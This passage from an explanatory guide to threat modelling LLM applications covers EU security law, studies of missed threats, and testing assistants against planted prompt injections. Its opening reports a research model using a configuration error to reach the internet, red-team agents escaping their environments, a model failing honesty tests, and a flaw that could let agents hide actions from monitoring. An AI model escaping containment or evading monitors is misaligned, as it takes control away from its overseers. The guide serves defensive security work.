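OpenAI met the requirements in August, but in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents attack its research environments, and the agents found ways to escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

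OpenAI cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). On 5 November, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, its model for finding security flaws and showing how attackers could use them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone approved for its advanced security work programme.

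Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which wrote the requirements and decided when its work met them. Outside checks were limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

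The case is still good evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure can stop delivery, and that it can stop some work while continuing the rest. It is weaker evidence about a retailer with four developers, who may have no other environment to move their work to.

### Duties that a risk acceptance cannot waive

A manager can accept a loss on the organisation's behalf but can't waive its legal duties. Two EU laws matter most for the security of AI products, and they cover different systems. Data protection law and customer contracts impose further duties.

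Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. An assistant that answers questions about kettles is probably not high-risk, but the same model would be if the retailer used it to screen job applicants. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), releasing a high-risk system under an open-source licence doesn't exempt it.

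Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act covers products with digital elements that connect to a device or network, and places duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors. The retailer's mobile app and the server software it needs may be covered. An assistant that customers reach only through the website probably isn't, though this is a question for the retailer's lawyers.

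| Duty | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Stand-alone high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems that are built into products or serve as their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Products with digital elements | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Products with digital elements | 11 December 2027 |

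The dates for the AI Act come from the law firm VdA, and those for the Cyber Resilience Act from Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Both laws have transitional rules for systems already on the market, so a team should check whether a later redesign would bring an older system under the new duties.

The AI Act now has a rule, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), for high-risk AI systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. A system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The rule doesn't cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

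The Cyber Resilience Act conflicts most directly with releasing while findings are open. Its Annex I requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where this applies given the manufacturer's risk assessment. A record of an exploitable flaw and a manager's agreement to ship it could become evidence that the company knew about the flaw. From December 2027, teams whose products fall under the Act will have to fix such flaws, or make them unexploitable, before release. Any earlier agreement to ship one should expire before then.

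The EU reporting duty already applies. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident or that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. Formally accepting a risk doesn't extend this deadline. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the 24 hours can start with a customer's complaint or a newspaper article, so the record should also name the person who decides, including at weekends, whether a complaint describes a real attack.

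## Checking the threat model and revising it after release

The fourth question is whether the team did a good enough job. Mbaka and Tuma note that threat analysis lacks a "definition-of-done". The question is easier to answer by checking separately whether the team found the important threats, whether the controls work, and whether the design assumptions are still true. The retailer could fail any one of these checks while passing the other two.

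| Check | How the retailer could fail only this one |
|---|---|
| Important threats found | The cap on refunds works and every recorded assumption holds, but nobody considered that the assistant can also issue vouchers |
| Controls work | The threat model lists large refunds and describes a daily cap, but the cap starts again from zero whenever the server restarts |
| Assumptions still true | The assistant passes every test in July; in September a manager adds a source of documents that carry no customer number, and the filter shows them to everyone |

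A penetration tester might find the faulty cap but has no reason to ask about next September. The team can do most of the first check before release, but it has to repeat the second whenever a control changes and keep repeating the third for as long as the system runs.

### How many threats people miss

The most detailed measurements of missed threats come from studies of ordinary software. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a system for producing and selling digital newspapers. Ten teams analysed a version with no security controls in the first two years, and four teams analysed one with login and access controls in the third. Security experts decided which threats in Microsoft's catalogue applied and marked the teams' reports against them.

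| Average per team | No controls | Login and access controls |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Person-hours spent | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Correct threats per hour of searching | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Applicable threats that the team missed | 64% | 69% |

The version with controls is more like a late-stage project, but only four teams analysed it, and one expert instead of two marked their work.

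Teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours didn't find more correct threats. The students rated the search as only moderately difficult and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found the search harder tended to do better. A team's confidence in its threat model is therefore weak evidence that the threat model is complete.

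These figures don't show how many important threats the students missed. Scandariato and colleagues counted every threat in the catalogue as missed if the report gave no example of it, even if the threat was minor. A team that found the three worst threats and ignored 40 trivial ones would score badly. The catalogue is also older than LLM applications, so a team could have scored perfectly without thinking of prompt injection.

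Even an incomplete analysis seemed to help. Before using STRIDE, all four third-year teams neglected authentication requirements, although their instructions asked for them, and assumed that some form of login existed. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of login attempts. This observation is preliminary and covers only four teams, but it shows that a threat model can expose an unstated assumption.

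### Missed threats in an AI system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests three published threat modelling methods on a small company's system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses a language model to help write market reports. The paper compares the threats identified by each method with the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. One of the ten categories, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, didn't apply to this system.

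| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
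| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The two better methods covered four of the nine categories. Jedrzejewski and colleagues had expected ordinary security practice to miss threats specific to language models, and here methods designed for AI also missed several. The most worrying gap for the retailer would be excessive agency, because that category includes a refund function that accepts any order number.

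The study covered a single system, and the researchers did the matching themselves, leaving out doubtful cases. OWASP's categories also aren't a list of flaws known to exist in that system. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods after reading a report on the results, but hadn't used the methods themselves. They named prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure as the most valuable findings, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

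The practitioner can fill some of a method's gaps by checking the threat model, as a last step, against a list from a different source, such as OWASP's. For each category on the list, she writes down where in the diagram it could occur or why it can't.

She can also ask a colleague to look for threats without seeing her list. Suppose she finds 12 serious threats, the colleague finds 10, and six are on both lists. If the two searches were independent and every threat was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because two people with similar training tend to find the same easy threats.

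Reviewing a finished list is less useful for this purpose, because a reviewer can reject bogus threats without noticing that real ones are missing. Extra diagrams may not help much with that review. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (2025) reports an experiment in which 98 students judged a mixture of real and invented threats. Students who already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, did no better when they were also given a data flow diagram.

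### Threat modelling in a running organisation

Some evidence on the second check, whether the controls work, comes from a large organisation. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) introduced threat modelling to New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. The 25 participants, over a third of the staff, took a one-hour class in Center of Gravity, a method from military planning. An analyst using it identifies the asset that everything else depends on, works out what that asset needs, and asks what could take those things away. Each participant then applied the method to their own job, which took 37 minutes on average.

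The participants proposed 147 measures. They said 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats listed in them, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out. After 30 days, 21 participants said they had put at least one measure into practice. Stevens and colleagues then examined 120 days of logs and reports to assess the effects of some of the measures.

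| Measure | Recorded result |
|---|---|
| 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A second login step for 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to take over five privileged accounts |
| A 24-hour trial in which outside researchers looked for flaws | Found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server, which staff fixed |

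These logs are better evidence than participants' opinions, but the study had no control group. Many of the measures were standard advice, and the city might have adopted them anyway, or after a different kind of training. The participants were also volunteers. The city's lead engineer for the sensors said that all 541 attempts could have succeeded without them, but it is unclear how many would have. Because the researchers had no independent list of threats, they couldn't measure what the participants had missed.

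The New York study, like the student experiment, was not about AI. Its most useful finding for someone who joins a project late is that two hours of each person's time led to changes in systems that were already running.

### Tests and signals for an assumption

The third check is to follow assumptions over time, which neither study did. The team can keep checking a recorded assumption with a repeated test, a monitored signal or both. In a repeated test, someone sends the system a known input and compares the result with what should happen if the assumption is true. A monitored signal is a count or event from live use that would change if the assumption became false. Tests can reveal a problem before anyone exploits it, but only for inputs that the team thought of. Signals cover real traffic but change only after something has gone wrong.

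| Part | Assumption | Repeated test | Monitored signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model ignores instructions in customers' tickets | Each night, plant harmless instructions in 300 test tickets and count how many the model follows | Refund requests that the refund function rejects, per 1,000 conversations |
| Index | Customers see only their own tickets | After each index update, search from one test account for a marked sentence in another's ticket | Any retrieved ticket whose author isn't the logged-in customer |
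| Tool | The refund function pays only on the customer's own orders | After each code change, call the function directly with another customer's order number | Any payment, according to the payment system's records, where the order belongs to someone else |

The tool's signal comes from the payment system because a faulty refund function might also write a faulty log. GitLab lists a test or an open issue beside each threat. Every issue should have a named person and a due date.

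Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, suggest many more signals. One is a document that keeps appearing in unrelated users' searches, which may mean that someone wrote it to do so. Others are sudden edits to a retrieved document, invisible characters in a message, and a long piece of text in a tool result that should be a yes or no. They also suggest looking for commands in retrieved text. The retailer would struggle to use that signal, because its help articles are full of commands such as "unplug the kettle before cleaning".

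These signals come from a position paper, so a team should test each one on a month of old logs and count the false alarms before asking anyone to respond to it. Someone should also trigger each signal on purpose now and then, because a count that stays at zero may mean either that nothing is wrong or that the logging has stopped.

### What a passing test shows

The refund function's ownership check is ordinary code that handles the same call the same way each time, so one passing test is strong evidence of how it handles that call. A model's output varies and can depend on details that seem irrelevant, so a planted instruction that fails in one test might work with an extra blank line. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports that small changes in wording, spacing and line breaks affected how well models sorted threats into STRIDE categories.

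Suppose the model follows a planted instruction with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%, because a clean run would be even less likely at any higher rate. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

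| Trials with no failures | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too few trials to use it | 95% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A model that fails 95% of the time can therefore pass a single test. After 300 passes with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300 = 1%, which may still be too high if an attacker can file many tickets.

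The trials have to be independent. If the 300 trials consist of ten wordings run 30 times each, and each wording either always works or never works, the team has really run only ten trials, and the bound is 26%. Using 300 different tickets that cover several techniques is better. Even then, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker can invent others.

A nightly test also needs a sensible alarm threshold. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, at least one of 300 trials will fail on about 45% of nights, and staff will soon ignore an alarm that sounds for a single failure. An alarm that needs at least four failures would sound about once in 300 nights at that rate, but on 85% of nights if a model update raised the rate to 2%. The team can combine results from different nights to get a tighter bound on the failure rate, but should start counting again when the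 model, the prompt or the retrieval settings change.

These alarm levels suit harms that the retailer can tolerate occasionally, such as a rejected refund request. The retailer needs to investigate every ticket shown to the wrong customer, whatever the rate.

### Events that should reopen the threat model

Nightly tests don't cover a threat that has only just become possible. Microsoft warns that model updates, new tools and changes in agents' behaviour outpace traditional reviews. GitLab tells its teams to revisit a threat model when a feature or its deployment context changes, or when a review finds gaps. For an LLM application, at least five events should lead to a review.

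| Event | What may no longer be true | How the team finds out |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any measured rate, such as how often the model follows planted instructions | The version recorded with each response |
| New data source | Who can write the text that the model reads | A nightly list of the sources in the index |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an old one | The most harm that a misled model can do | An automatic check that stops a release if the list of tools or permissions has changed |
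| New user group | Who the users are, what they want and what they may see | The person who approves the new group |
| Incident or near miss | Whatever the attacker or accident got past | Alerts, help-desk complaints and reports from companies with similar systems |

A new user group is the easiest change to miss because the code may not change. Suppose the retailer opens the assistant to business customers. Ten employees of a hotel share one account, so a porter can now read the manager's complaint about a colleague. The filter still works as designed, but the assumption that each account belongs to one person is now false. No test would fail, so the sales department has to know to report the new user group.

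An expired risk acceptance should also lead to a review of the assumptions behind it.

### Reviewing only the affected assumptions

A review that starts from the beginning each time is so much work that teams will probably avoid it. After release, however, a late team can at last follow Shostack's advice to concentrate on what people are changing now. If the record links each assumption to parts of the diagram, the practitioner can select the ones that matter:

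1. Mark what changed, and follow the arrows to everything that its data or requests can reach.
2. Collect the assumptions linked to those parts and rerun their tests. If an assumption has no test, ask the person responsible for it.
3. For each assumption that is now false, restore the threats it had excluded and choose a response.
4. Look for new threats wherever a new arrow crosses a trust boundary.
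5. Reread the worst outcomes and ask whether the change adds a route to any of them.

When the team adopts a new model version, for example, it needs to measure the model's behaviour again, in addition to the other work of replacing a model. The new version doesn't affect who owns an order or who can edit a help article, so the team doesn't need to recheck those assumptions.

The last step catches assumptions that the links miss. Suppose that in October the retailer gives the assistant a tool for changing a delivery address. The practitioner follows the links to the assumption that tools act only on the customer's own orders, and its test passes. The links don't lead her to the assumption that nobody can gain more than £1,000 a day by misleading the assistant, because the team linked it to the refund function. That assumption is now false, because an attacker who gets an instruction into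 two customers' conversations could have two £800 coffee machines sent to his own address, and the refund cap wouldn't stop him.

This kind of review also depends on an accurate diagram. If an incident follows a route missing from the diagram, the practitioner can't rely on it to identify the affected assumptions. She should capture real requests again and correct the diagram before selecting anything from it.
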